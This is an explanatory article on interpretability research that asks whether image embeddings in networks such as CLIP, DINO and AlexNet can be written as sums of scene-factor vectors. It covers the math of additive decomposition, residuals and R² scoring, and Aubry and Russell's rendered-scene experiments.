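# Can Image Representations Be Written as Sums of Scene Factors?

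## What does it mean to say that an image representation is a sum of scene factors?

A neural network for images turns a picture into numbers through a series of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the previous layer and computes a new list, until the last layer outputs a label or a match with a caption. The list a layer computes for a picture is called its representation, or embedding, of that picture. It usually contains several hundred numbers, and a person can rarely interpret any one of them alone. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks compute, therefore look for other ways to decompose the list.

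Take a photograph of a red chair, seen from the left, under a lamp. One proposal is that the network's vector z for this photograph is close to a sum:

z = m + u(chair) + u(red) + u(left) + u(lamp)

Scene factors are properties of a scene, such as object category, colour, viewpoint and lighting, that an experimenter can vary one at a time. The proposal is that an image's representation z is the sum of m, the average representation over a whole set of pictures, and one vector u for each factor's value. Each u has the same number of entries as z. For example, red is one value of the factor colour, and its factor vector u(red) is in practice usually the average representation of all red pictures minus m. If the proposal holds, replacing a red chair with a blue one, with the same camera position and lamp, changes only the colour term.

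The residual is whatever the sum misses. Any network's representations can be written as a sum plus a residual, so the claim has content only if the residual is small. *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery* (Aubry and Russell, 2015) first studied this question in large networks, using rendered 3D models. Those networks were convolutional, meaning they slid small learned filters across the image. Much of the later evidence comes from three other families of networks. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. SigLIP does nearly the same, but scores each picture-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch. DINO uses no captions or labels, and learns by making the vectors for different crops of the same picture agree.

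### Four claims under one name

Someone who says that a network represents scenes "linearly" may mean any of four things.

One is that a linear readout can recover the factor. A linear readout, or linear probe, multiplies each number in the representation by a fixed weight and adds up the products to get a score. For colour it has one set of weights w and one offset b per colour, and it answers with the colour j that has the highest score:

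w(j) · z + b(j)

The claim is that some choice of weights gives the right answer for every picture. Geometrically, this means that flat boundaries separate the red pictures from the blue ones, but the red pictures can lie anywhere within their region.

Additivity is the equation for the red chair, with little or no residual. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, give an equivalent condition that is easier to picture: a set of vectors has this form exactly when the difference between any two of them ignores the factor values that the two have in common. Repainting must move the representation by the same vector whether the object is a chair or a car:

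z(blue chair) − z(red chair) = z(blue car) − z(red car)

The four points then form a parallelogram. If they do not, colour and category interact, and no separate colour and category vectors can add up to all four representations. A sum requires repainting to move the representation in the same direction and by the same distance for cars and chairs. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, set out a looser condition, under which the direction must be the same but the distance may be greater for cars than for chairs.

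Orthogonality concerns angles between factors. Changing the colour should move the representation at right angles to the movement that a change of viewpoint produces:

[u(red) − u(blue)] · [u(left) − u(right)] = 0

The dot means to multiply the two vectors number by number and add the results. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) point out in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that the condition applies only across factors, so it doesn't constrain the angle between red and blue, which are two values of the same factor.

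Straightness, finally, is about the values of a single factor. They lie along one line if each factor vector is a multiple of a common direction d:

u(value) = a(value) × d

The representation might plausibly move along a straight line as the lamp gets brighter. A full turn of the chair is less likely to produce a straight line, because the last view is next to the first, while the ends of a line are its two farthest points. Researchers usually check for straightness with principal component analysis. The variance of a set of vectors is their average squared distance from their mean, and the analysis finds the direction along which the variance is largest, then the largest at right angles to that, and so on. If the first direction accounts for nearly all the variance among a factor's vectors, the factor is close to straight, whereas a circle needs two directions. A factor with only two values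 always passes because two points always lie on a line, so experiments that only compare lamp on with lamp off cannot test straightness.

### What follows from what

When all four claims hold, the image representations form a rectangular grid with one axis per factor. Uselis and colleagues treat this as the ideal case. It is probably what many people imagine when they hear "linear", and it makes the claims seem more dependent on one another than they are.

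A representation can have perfect readouts and orthogonal, straight factors without being a sum of those factors. Suppose a toy network represents each picture by three numbers, (s, t, s × t), where s is −1 for red and +1 for blue, and t is −1 for a car and +1 for a chair. The sign of the first number gives the colour and the sign of the second gives the category, so both readouts are perfect. The average vectors are (−1, 0, 0) for red and (1, 0, 0) for blue, and (0, −1, 0) for cars and (0, 1, 0) for chairs, so each factor lies on a straight line and the two lines are orthogonal. But the third number is pure interaction between colour and category, so the sum misses it, and with it a third of the variance. Repainting a chair from red to blue moves the representation by (2, 0, 2), while repainting a car moves it by (2, 0, −2), which is at right angles to the chair's movement.

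So perfect readouts do not guarantee additivity, even when combined with orthogonality and straightness. Uselis and colleagues built similar cases with two factors in three dimensions. Linear readouts classified every point correctly, while the sum reproduced as little as 32 per cent of the variance in one case and 83 per cent in another. This can happen because a readout classifies a picture correctly if its point lies anywhere in the right cell between the boundaries. Adding more values per factor does not solve the problem. To derive additivity from readouts, they had to add further requirements, for instance that a readout retrained on a different selection of combinations should give the same probabilities.

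The converse fails as well. A network that discards colour altogether has u(red) = u(blue) = 0, and its representations may add perfectly while no readout can find the colour. Or two factors may push along the same line. If "blue" and "seen from the right" each add 1 to the same coordinate and nothing else, a blue chair from the left and a red chair from the right get identical vectors. Additivity does yield a readout once the values of a factor have distinct vectors and no movement made of colour changes can also be made out of changes in the other factors. Where the factors are orthogonal, an easy recipe is enough: pick the colour whose factor vector lies nearest to z − m. That is itself a linear readout, since the squared distance is

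|z − m|² − 2 u · (z − m) + |u|²

and the first term is the same for every candidate colour.

In an additive representation, the contributions of different factors can be at any angle to each other, and each contribution can follow a curve as its factor varies. For example, combining two colours with two viewpoints gives four points that form a parallelogram, which need not be a rectangle. The contribution of viewpoint can also trace a circle as the viewpoint changes and still add to the contribution of colour.

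Unlike the other three, orthogonality depends on how angles are measured, a point that *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) helps make precise. An invertible linear map of the representation space preserves lines and parallelograms, and a readout still works once its weights are adjusted, but the map can change angles. Whenever factors add and their movements do not overlap, some such map makes them orthogonal, so the claim means little without a chosen way to measure angles. For language models, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proved that training does not determine this choice, because one can transform the context vectors and apply the opposite transformation to the word vectors without changing any predicted probability. The claim has a firmer basis in CLIP,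 which compares images with captions by the angle between their vectors.

The weights of a colour readout can differ in direction from the colour part of the representation, although the two are often confused because both are lists of several hundred numbers. Suppose that a step in colour adds (1, 0) and a step in viewpoint adds (1, 1). A colour readout has to ignore viewpoint, so its weights must be perpendicular to (1, 1), for example (1, −1). Adding those weights to a representation to change its colour moves it two steps forward in colour and one step back in viewpoint.

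### Why explanation by factors needs the sum

If image representations are sums of scene factors, a person has far fewer vectors to examine. With k factors of n values each, there are n^k possible scenes but only n·k factor vectors. Uselis and colleagues use a version of dSprites, a collection of simple computer-drawn shapes, that has 3 shapes, 6 sizes, and 10 values each for colour, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position, for a total of 180,000 combinations. If the factors add, a mean and 49 factor vectors describe the representations of all these combinations, and a person could conceivably look through that many vectors.

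This saving requires a strong assumption. Trager and colleagues prove that vectors that add in this way span at most 1 + (n₁ − 1) + … + (n_k − 1) dimensions, where n₁ to n_k are the numbers of values each factor can take. For the dSprites set the limit is 44, while the representation in one large CLIP model has 768 dimensions. Arbitrary vectors would not fit in so few dimensions, so even a rough fit is informative.

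A sum also lets researchers handle the parts one at a time. Aubry and Russell hoped to transform images directly in the space of representations and to compare objects across viewpoints. Subtracting u(left) from the representation of one chair and u(right) from that of another should leave vectors that can be compared. Trager and colleagues considered composite labels such as "a red chair". To match an image against every such label, CLIP needs one comparison per combination. If the label vectors add, it needs only one per colour and one per object, because the score for the whole label is the sum of the scores for its parts. Trager and colleagues call these parts "ideal words", and also propose strengthening or weakening individual factors after training.

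Being able to read a factor out of a representation does not guarantee that one can swap it. To turn a red chair blue, one computes z − u(red) + u(blue). In the toy network, this moves the red chair from (−1, 1, −1) to (1, 1, −1), but the real blue chair is at (1, 1, 1). A colour readout would still classify the edited vector as blue, even though no picture in the set has that vector.

Even when a representation is an exact sum, the vector for "red" has only a relative meaning. Adding a fixed vector to every colour part and subtracting it from every viewpoint part leaves all the totals unchanged. The usual remedy is to require that each factor's vectors average to zero, which makes them unique. But u(red) then measures how red differs from the other colours in the collection, so adding purple chairs would generally change it.

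### The linear representation hypothesis

The assumption about scene factors is related to the broader linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts are directions in activation space, the space of all vectors that a layer can produce. The hypothesis goes back to word vectors, where king − man + woman is close to queen. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) credit the term's current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. They counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

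Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the hypothesis as a weighted sum of feature vectors:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_m v_m

This sum looks like the one for the red chair, but its terms differ. The features v form an open-ended list and may outnumber the dimensions, but most are absent from any given input. Each feature has a single direction, and the directions are nearly orthogonal, so the inner product x · v approximately recovers a feature's weight. Scene factors are few, the experimenter chooses them in advance, and every picture has exactly one value of each. The vectors for a factor's values may also trace a curve.

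Writers differ on which of the four claims the hypothesis includes. Park and colleagues found three meanings in use: that all changes in a concept share one direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. They needed proofs to connect the three. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) assumes probing, steering and additive mixture together as aspects of "linearity". That is a legitimate modelling choice, but it makes it easy to take evidence for one as evidence for the others.

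Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper, later called its definition confusing. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he wrote that it had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, by adding together and by scaling with intensity. Olah thought the second claim was much deeper, because most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions, whereas many questions would reopen if features did not add. The first claim has known counterexamples. Lee and colleagues list language models that arrange the days of the week and the months in circles. These circles refute the strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, but they do not contradict additivity.

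Lee and colleagues give two cautions that also apply to images. A successful readout shows that a representation contains some information, but it takes an intervention to show that later layers use it. The same is true of a sum that fits well. They also argue that a claim of linearity can be tested only for a stated model, layer, feature and set of inputs. For example, in a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, linear readouts for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy in a middle layer rose to 99 per cent.

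## How is the decomposition computed, and what counts as a good fit?

Computing the decomposition takes little more than averaging. Aubry and Russell worked out the procedure for rendered scenes, where an experimenter controls every factor, and later studies mostly follow the same steps.

The experimenter chooses the factors, picks a list of values for each, and renders a picture for every combination of values. Aubry and Russell, for example, rendered 1,261 computer models of chairs from 36 angles each, for a total of 45,396 pictures. The experimenter runs each picture through the network and records the vector that one chosen layer computes for it, then subtracts the mean of all these vectors from each one to centre them. The factor vector for one value, such as a view from 40 degrees, is the average of the centred vectors of all the pictures with that value. Subtracting a picture's factor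 vectors from its centred vector leaves the residual.

The averaging works because every value of one factor occurs equally often with every value of the others. The pictures from 40 degrees show each chair exactly once, so the contributions of the individual chairs, which average to zero, drop out. This leaves only what all views from 40 degrees have in common.

In symbols, let θ be the full list of factor values in a picture, θ_k the value of the k-th factor, and F(θ) the picture's vector minus the mean. Then

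F(θ) = Σ F_k(θ_k) + Δ(θ)

where F_k(θ_k) is the factor vector for the k-th factor, the sum runs over all factors, and Δ(θ) is the residual. The variance splits in the same way:

var(F) = Σ var(F_k) + var(Δ)

Dividing by var(F) turns each term into a share of the total variance. Aubry and Russell read a factor's share as a measure of how strongly the layer responds to it, and the residual's share as a measure of how badly the factors separate. The explained variance R² is the sum of the factors' shares, or 1 − var(Δ)/var(F).

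Variances add up like this only if the cross terms average to zero. Squaring a sum such as F_shape + F_colour produces a cross term, twice the dot product of the two vectors. In a full grid, every shape occurs once with every colour, so the average of all the dot products equals the dot product of the two averages, which are both zero. The cross terms involving the residual also average to zero. Averaged over all the cubes, F(θ) is by definition the factor vector for "cube", and the other factors contribute nothing, so the residual averages to zero over the cubes. The same holds for every other value of every factor.

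This makes the terms uncorrelated, but the factors need not be orthogonal. Suppose the shape vectors are (2, 0) and (−2, 0) and the colour vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Shape and colour then vary along the same line. Their dot products over the four combinations are 2, −2, −2 and 2, which average to zero, so the variances still add. This cancellation comes from the grid and would occur with any network.

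### Why the residual is the only evidence

Trager and colleagues proved that the averages are also the best factor vectors, in that no other set leaves a smaller average squared residual over the grid. The proof sets the derivative of the average squared residual to zero. For "red", this means that the residuals of all red pictures must average to zero. Since the other factors cancel out among the red pictures, the only vector that meets this condition is the average of the red pictures minus the overall mean. The result holds for any measure of length that comes from an inner product, so stretching some directions of the space and shrinking others changes the measured size of the residual but not the best sum.

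Averaging produces a vector for "red" even when the representations are random, so only a small residual can be evidence that the network represents redness separately from shape. How small the residual must be depends on several choices that the formula doesn't specify.

### A worked example

The example below has a grid of two shapes and two colours, and a layer with only two numbers. The mean of the four vectors is (0, 0). The shape vectors are the average of the two cubes, (2, 0), and the average of the two spheres, (−2, 0). The colour vectors are (0, 1) for red and (0, −1) for blue.

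| Picture | Vector | Sum of factor vectors | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cube | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| blue cube | (1, −1) | (2, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| red sphere | (−3, 1) | (−2, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| blue sphere | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) | (1, 0) |

The squared lengths of the four vectors are 10, 2, 10 and 2, so the total variance is 24/4 = 6. Shape accounts for 4 of it, colour for 1 and the residual for 1. R² is therefore 5/6, or 83 per cent.

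Linear readouts recover both factors perfectly, since the sign of the first number gives the shape and the sign of the second gives the colour. But the interaction is as large as the entire effect of colour. The R² is still 83 per cent because most of the explained variance comes from shape.

A harder test is to hide one combination and predict it from the others. If the factors add, the blue sphere must lie at

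red sphere + blue cube − red cube = (−3, 1) + (1, −1) − (3, 1) = (−5, −1)

It actually lies at (−1, −1), four units away. Guessing the mean of the three known vectors, (1/3, 1/3), would have come closer. The fit on the full grid missed the same picture by only one unit, because the averages included the blue sphere, which pulled them towards it.

The ratio of four to one holds for any two-by-two grid. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* (Trager, Achille and colleagues, 2024) shows that the interaction term for such a grid is a quarter of the amount by which the four points fail to form a parallelogram. The two tests give more similar results in larger grids. If a balanced grid has N combinations and the sum has p free vectors (the mean, plus one fewer than the number of values for each factor), leaving out a single combination multiplies its error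 by 1/(1 − p/N). This factor is 4 for a two-by-two grid, where p is 3, but only 1.23 for a ten-by-ten grid, where p is 19. In a large grid, testing on left-out combinations is much stricter only if the experimenter leaves out many at once.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) proves that if two factors with n values each add exactly, and their vectors are as independent as the sum allows, seeing each value in two combinations is enough to determine the rest. With ten shapes and ten colours, the representations of 80 combinations can be worked out from the other 20, which is close to the fewest possible. A red cube and a blue cube give the difference between red and blue, the blue cube and a blue sphere give the difference between cube and sphere, and so on until every value is connected to every other. The paper also tests trained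 networks by recovering the factor vectors from two combinations per value and using them to classify pictures of the unseen combinations.

A predicted vector can be classified correctly even when it is inaccurate. The predicted blue sphere at (−5, −1) is far from the real one, but the readouts would still label it as blue and as a sphere. However, predicting the red cube from the other three pictures gives (−1, 1), which the shape readout would label as a sphere.

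### Which pictures go into the grid

Changing the range of a factor can change the score even if the network stays the same. Suppose one coordinate of a representation equals an object's size times its brightness. If both factors take the values 1 and 2, the coordinate is 1, 2, 2 or 4, and a sum reproduces 95 per cent of its variance. If both take the values 1 and 10, the coordinate ranges from 1 to 100, and a sum reproduces 75 per cent. Almost any smooth function is approximately additive over a narrow range. Sampling more values within the same range matters much less. Aubry and Russell checked that denser sampling left the factors' shares of the variance unchanged.

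Some ranges make additivity impossible. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so any network must give the two pictures the same vector. A heart looks different, and if the network gives it a different vector, a quarter turn affects hearts but not squares. No training could remove this interaction. In 2025, Uselis and colleagues avoided the problem by using only the heart from the dSprites collection. In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues kept all three shapes but limited orientation to less than a quarter turn. That removes the exact repeats, although a square turned by 80 degrees still looks much like an unturned one.

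Missing combinations cause a different problem, because the simple averages no longer give the best fit. Take four vectors that add perfectly, (2, 1) for the red cube, (2, −1) for the blue cube, (−2, 1) for the red sphere and (−2, −1) for the blue sphere, and remove the blue sphere. The only blue picture left is a cube, so the average for "blue" now includes part of the contribution from "cube". Adding up the averages puts the red cube at (4/3, 2/3) instead of (2, 1), so there appears to be a residual even though the vectors add perfectly. Correlated factors cause a milder form of the same error, for instance if most of the cubes in a collection are red. Unequal frequencies alone do not cause it. The proof by Trager and colleagues allows some values to count more than others, provided that the weight of each combination is the product of the weights of its values, meaning that the factors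 are statistically independent.

The remedy is to solve for the factor vectors by least squares instead of averaging. Each image gives one equation, which sets its vector equal to the sum of its factor vectors, and the least-squares solution is the set of factor vectors that comes closest to satisfying all the equations together. Uselis and colleagues needed this for ImageNet-AO, a collection of images each labelled with an adjective and a noun. They kept the 80 most common adjectives and the 80 most common nouns, which make 6,400 possible pairs, but there were only 3,243 images, so many pairs had none. The equations still determined all 160 factor vectors, except that a fixed vector can always be added to every adjective vector and subtracted from every noun vector without changing the sums.

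*Compositionality with Primitives* (Vaish, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) still uses averages for everyday photographs, but with two changes. First, it gives more weight to photographs that match their label better, as measured by the network's own text encoder. Second, it accounts for the fact that CLIP scales every vector to length 1, which places the representations on a sphere, where the sum of two points generally falls off the surface. It uses an existing method that flattens the sphere around the mean of the representations, much as a map flattens the globe around one city, and then takes the averages on the flat surface. Photographs seldom cover every pair of attribute and object, so the least-squares guarantee does not extend to these averages.

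Vaish and colleagues recognise attribute-object pairs that were absent from training, such as a sliced banana when the training set had only sliced bread and whole bananas. They score a photograph against the attribute and against the object and add the two scores, and they found that this is enough without building a vector for the pair. The result is useful for recognition but is weak evidence for additivity, because the pair with the highest total is always the best attribute together with the best object, each chosen on its own. The method therefore succeeds whenever one can read out both the attribute and the object.

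### What a residual contains

If a grid has one picture per combination of factor values and no factor outside the list varies, as in the 2026 paper's dSprites grid, the whole residual is interaction between factors. Trager, Achille and colleagues split an embedding into a mean, one term for each factor, one for each pair of factors, one for each group of three, and so on. The term for a pair, such as shape and colour, is the average embedding of all pictures that share both values, minus the mean and the two factor vectors. With six factors there are 64 terms, and 57 of them end up in the residual, 15 for pairs and 42 for larger groups. A single R² doesn't show whether the residual comes from one pair of factors or all of them, but anyone with the full grid can compute the terms separately.

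Many experiments put several different pictures into each cell, as one may call a combination's place in the grid. The residual of a picture then has two parts:

residual = (average of its cell − sum of factor vectors) + (picture − average of its cell)

The first part is interaction between factors. The second is all the variation within the cell, which can be large even when the factors' effects are perfectly additive.

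Suppose, in the example of cubes and spheres, that each cell holds two pictures, one with the lamp on and one with it off, and that the lamp's only effect is to add 1 to or subtract 1 from a third number. This effect is perfectly additive. If lighting is left out of the list of factors, however, the total variance is 7 and the residual is 2, so R² falls from 5/6 to 5/7. Adding lighting to the list raises R² to 6/7. Averaging the two pictures in each cell before the analysis instead returns it to 5/6, so all three values are correct for the same network.

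Uselis and colleagues worked with such cells in 2025. They labelled two factors, let others such as position and orientation vary freely, and computed R² over individual pictures, with 100 pictures per combination. They reported the score only for networks they had trained to recognise the two labelled factors. They omitted it for large pretrained networks because these may encode much other information, which would have counted as residual.

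Holding a factor fixed keeps it from adding to the residual, but also hides its interactions with other factors. When Aubry and Russell studied colour, lighting and position, they showed every object from the front to save computation, so they could not detect any interaction between colour and viewpoint.

### Which directions count

R² weights each direction of the representation by its variance, so a few high-variance directions can determine the score. Uselis and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up two-dimensional representation that responds strongly to one factor and not at all to the other, yet has an R² of 0.991. A reader who saw only this number would conclude that both factors contribute additively, even though the representation doesn't encode one of them.

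They address this by whitening the vectors, which means finding their principal components and rescaling each to a variance of 1 so that all components count equally. A perfect sum still has an R² of 1 after whitening. The R² of the made-up representation drops from 0.991 to 0.564, and that of a second one, with noise alongside a strong factor, drops from 0.813 to 0.509.

The whitened R² is the average of the components' scores. In the example of cubes and spheres, the sum reproduces 4 of the first number's variance of 5, and all of the second number's variance of 1. Whitening gives (4/5 + 1)/2 = 0.9, which is higher than the original 0.83 because the interaction is in the dominant direction. So a whitened score is not always stricter. It can also exaggerate small differences, since a direction in which the vectors barely differ counts as much as the direction that separates cubes from spheres.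 And 0.564 is still a fairly high score for a representation that has lost one of its two factors.

Whitening all 768 dimensions of a large CLIP model would heavily weight directions unrelated to the factors under study. Uselis and colleagues therefore train a linear readout for each factor and project the vectors onto the space spanned by the readouts' weights before whitening. For their dSprites grid, this space has at most 49 dimensions. Anything outside it is excluded from both the total variance and the residual. This addresses the difficulty that had kept them from scoring pretrained networks a year earlier.

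Projection also changes what R² measures. In the earlier toy network with the vectors (s, t, s × t), the readouts need only the first two numbers. Projecting onto those removes the interaction and raises R² from 2/3 to 1. A projected score describes the part of the representation that linear readouts use, which is the part that matters for predicting whether a readout will work on new combinations. Editing a representation by swapping factor vectors requires knowing about the rest as well, because later layers may respond to it.

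The projected score also depends on the readouts. Uselis and colleagues found that the score rises with the share of combinations used to train the readouts, levels off, and then jumps when nearly all combinations are used. The ranking of the networks stayed the same, so comparisons between networks are more reliable than the absolute scores.

### What to compare the score with

If each of N combinations had an unrelated random vector, the sum would still explain (p − 1)/(N − 1) of the variance on average, where p is again the number of free vectors. For a two-by-two grid that is 2/3, which makes the 5/6 in the worked example much less impressive. For the dSprites grid it is 43/179,999, or about 0.02 per cent, so this effect hardly matters there.

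Random vectors are too weak a baseline for a real network, however, because the pictures themselves have structure. In one experiment, Aubry and Russell used a square of one colour on a background of another. The square's pixels depend only on the first colour and the background's only on the second, so the pixel values are already an exact sum of a term for each colour, with an R² of 1. A high score on such pictures may just mean that the network has preserved this structure.

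An untrained network makes a better baseline. It has the same layers as the trained one but random starting weights, so any additivity in its vectors comes from the pictures and the architecture. Uselis and colleagues used an untrained copy of a large CLIP model, and its projected and whitened scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.42 depending on the collection of pictures. A trained model's score of 0.45 could therefore be a clear sign of learned structure on one collection but barely exceed the baseline on another.

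For text, Trager and colleagues found that an untrained encoder's vectors were already roughly additive. This is because captions such as "a photo of a red car" and "a photo of a blue car" share most of their words, and even random weights turn shared words into shared parts of the vector. The parallelogram formed by "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", which have no words in common, was visible only in the trained encoder.

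The same comparison shows why the residual should be measured relative to the distance between vectors. On adjective-noun labels from the MIT-States dataset, the average squared residual was about 40 per cent of the average squared distance between labels for the untrained encoder and 29 per cent for the trained one. The residual itself was larger after training, at 0.23 against 0.04, but the distance had grown proportionally more, from 0.10 to 0.78.

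## What did tests with controlled scenes find in convolutional networks?

Aubry and Russell tested three convolutional networks that were popular in 2015. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, sorts photographs into object categories. Places has the same architecture but was trained on photographs of scenes rather than single objects. VGG sorts objects as AlexNet does but has a somewhat different architecture. In each network, they examined three successive layers near the output, called pool5, fc6 and fc7. Each number in pool5 corresponds to a particular region of the picture, while each number in fc6 and fc7 can depend on the whole picture.

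The scenes contained 3D models of 1,261 chairs, 701 sofas, 485 cars, 258 beds and 191 toilets. One factor was always "style", meaning which model the picture shows. Aubry and Russell paired it with one other factor at a time: 36 camera angles, 36 positions in the picture, 40 sizes, 36 positions of the light, 125 colours of the object, or 125 colours of the background. They fitted a separate sum to each class of object. Each combination of style and the other factor has exactly one picture, so the whole residual is interaction between the two.

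### How much the sum missed

The table gives the residual's share of the variance as a percentage, averaged over the five classes. "Viewpoint" is also averaged over the tests of camera angle, position and size.

| Factor paired with style | Network | pool5 | fc6 | fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | AlexNet | 45.0 | 40.3 | 35.0 |
| | Places | 46.8 | 39.5 | 32.9 |
| | VGG | 52.4 | 39.3 | 31.5 |
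| Object colour | AlexNet | 20.3 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| | Places | 27.7 | 29.3 | 24.8 |
| | VGG | 26.0 | 25.9 | 23.6 |
| Background colour | AlexNet | 19.0 | 24.4 | 23.9 |
| | Places | 24.2 | 29.7 | 24.0 |
| | VGG | 19.5 | 22.0 | 20.4 |

Aubry and Russell concluded that features which vary along two factors "can often be approximated by a linear combination" of features for each factor, especially in the higher layers. The fit is far better than chance. If the chair pictures in the camera-angle test had unrelated random vectors, a sum would explain about 3 per cent of the variance. But "approximated" overstates the fit for viewpoint, where the sum leaves between a third and a half of the variance unexplained. For colour, it leaves between a fifth and three tenths unexplained. Aubry and Russell did not compare these results with an untrained network, so their figures do not show how much of the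 fit came from training.

Turning the object relative to the camera gives a worse fit than the viewpoint average suggests, because that average also includes changes of size, which fit much better. *Supplementary material for ICCV submission 667*, the supplement to Aubry and Russell's paper, lists the results for each class and factor separately. For camera angle alone, the residual averages 52.4 per cent in AlexNet's pool5 and 40.8 per cent in fc7, and VGG's figures are 58.3 and 40.2 per cent. For changes of size, AlexNet's figures are 35.2 and 30.5 per cent.

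The claim about higher layers holds on average for viewpoint, but not for colour. In AlexNet, the residual rises from pool5 to fc7 in both colour tests, and in VGG it rises slightly for background colour. Viewpoint also has exceptions, such as when cars move across the picture and AlexNet's residual rises from 25.4 per cent in pool5 to 28.0 per cent in fc7.

Aubry and Russell also ran the viewpoint test on GoogLeNet, a deeper network built from modules that apply filters of several sizes in parallel. The residual tended to shrink towards the output, though unevenly. It was always smaller for the 5×5 filters than for the 1×1 filters, whose residual stayed large until near the end of the network.

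Each grid has only two factors, so none of these tests could detect a three-way interaction, such as the effect of the light depending jointly on the object's shape and the camera angle. They also could not detect an interaction between two factors if neither was style.

### Does the viewpoint vector fit every object?

The residual's share of the total variance depends both on how much a factor moves the representation and on how much of that movement is the same for every object. The second can be calculated from the published shares. When one chair is turned through all 36 angles, the resulting vectors have a certain variance. Averaged over all chairs, this variance equals viewpoint's share plus the residual's share. Only viewpoint's share is common to all the chairs, so dividing it by that sum gives the fraction of the movement that a single set of viewpoint vectors can reproduce. The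 next table gives this fraction in per cent, calculated from the averages over the five classes, from pool5 to fc7.

| Factor | AlexNet | Places | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 37 → 31 | 36 → 35 | 29 → 28 |
| Object colour | 53 → 51 | 46 → 58 | 37 → 51 |
| Background colour | 48 → 38 | 50 → 59 | 32 → 41 |

By this measure, viewpoint does not become more additive in the higher layers. The residual shrinks there because the representation varies less with viewpoint overall. Colour becomes more additive in the higher layers of Places and VGG because it accounts for more of the variance there, even though the residual barely changes in some of those tests.

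For style, the higher layers do separate the factors better. Style accounts for 28.2 per cent of the variance in AlexNet's pool5 and 49.4 per cent in fc7. The share of the difference between objects that stays the same from every viewpoint rises from 39 per cent in pool5 to 59 per cent in fc7, and from 34 to 64 per cent in VGG. One would hope for this from networks trained to recognise objects. The higher layers make it easier to tell which object is in the picture from any viewpoint, but they do not make it easier to describe the viewpoint independently of the object.

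In AlexNet's fc7 layer, about 40 per cent of the change in the representation when a car turns is common to all cars, but for chairs the figure is only about 10 per cent. Most cars have roughly the same shape, whereas an office chair and a deckchair show quite different parts as they turn. Subtracting one viewpoint vector from a chair's representation and adding another would therefore miss most of the change.

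Style is also a broader factor than viewpoint or colour. A style vector represents everything that distinguishes one model from the others, including its proportions, materials and number of legs, and the decomposition does not divide it further. In AlexNet's fc7, six principal components on average cover 95 per cent of the variance in the 36 viewpoint vectors, but it takes 97 to cover the same share for the style vectors.

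### Lighting

Aubry and Russell leave lighting out of their main tables but report it in the supplement for two classes of object, apparently cars and chairs. They moved the light from left to right and from front to back. Its position accounted for 0.9 to 1.7 per cent of the variance in one class and 0.1 to 0.2 per cent in the other, while the residual accounted for 21.4 to 26.0 per cent and 6.0 to 8.1 per cent respectively. They note that the light is not well separated from the style and matters much less than the other factors.

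For the second class, the sum of style and lighting has an R² of 0.94 in AlexNet's fc7, the best fit in the whole study. Style alone accounts for 93.8 per cent of the variance, lighting for 0.2 per cent and the residual for 6.0 per cent, so the R² is high even though the sum describes the effect of lighting poorly. Only about 3 per cent of the variance caused by moving the lamp is the same for every object, and in the first class the figure is at most 7 per cent. A lamp on the left brightens the surfaces that face left, and those are in different places on different objects, so a single vector for "lit from the left" can describe little of the change.

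### Coloured squares and real photographs

A simpler test, using pictures of a coloured square on a coloured background, gave a surprisingly poor fit. The pixel values in these pictures are an exact sum, yet Aubry and Russell measured residuals of 35.5 to 42.9 per cent in the networks' layers, so the networks introduced interactions that the pictures did not contain. Contrast is one likely source of these interactions. Convolutional networks detect edges early on, and whether the square has a visible edge depends on both colours; a red square on a red background, for example, has none.

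The residual is larger here than in the tests of colour and style, although the pictures are much simpler. In those tests, style accounts for between 40 and 71 per cent of the variance, leaving less for the residual. With only two colours, the test here has no such dominant factor to raise the score.

Rendered objects might also differ from real ones, so Aubry and Russell repeated the viewpoint test on ETH-80, a collection of photographs that shows each object from many sides. The average residual in AlexNet was 43.0 per cent in pool5, 42.0 in fc6 and 40.0 in fc7. In the supplement, they describe the differences between layers as "less obvious". The trend also varied by class, with the residual falling from 49.9 to 39.6 per cent for apples but rising slightly for cars, from 36.7 to 37.5. ETH-80 has few objects per class, and they resemble one another, so style can explain less of the variation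 than in the collections of 3D models.

They also used the renderings to estimate which way chairs in photographs were facing. They matched each of 1,000 photographs to the rendered view with the most similar vector, among 144 views of every chair model. The estimated orientation was within 20 degrees of the correct one for 60 per cent of the photographs with pool5, 39 per cent with fc6 and 26 per cent with fc7. These results show that renderings and photographs receive comparable vectors. The lower accuracy in the higher layers also fits the interpretation that those layers have a smaller residual because they lose information about viewpoint. However, the matching compares whole vectors, so it would work equally well if the contributions of style and viewpoint did not add.

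### Cars, chairs and mirror images

Aubry and Russell plotted the viewpoint vectors along their first two principal components. In AlexNet's pool5, left-facing and right-facing views of a chair lie far apart, while those of a car lie close together. Cars and most chairs are symmetric, so the left-facing view is the mirror image of the right-facing one. A car in profile looks much the same when mirrored, because it has a wheel near each end and a cabin in the middle, but mirroring a chair in profile moves its tall back to the opposite end.

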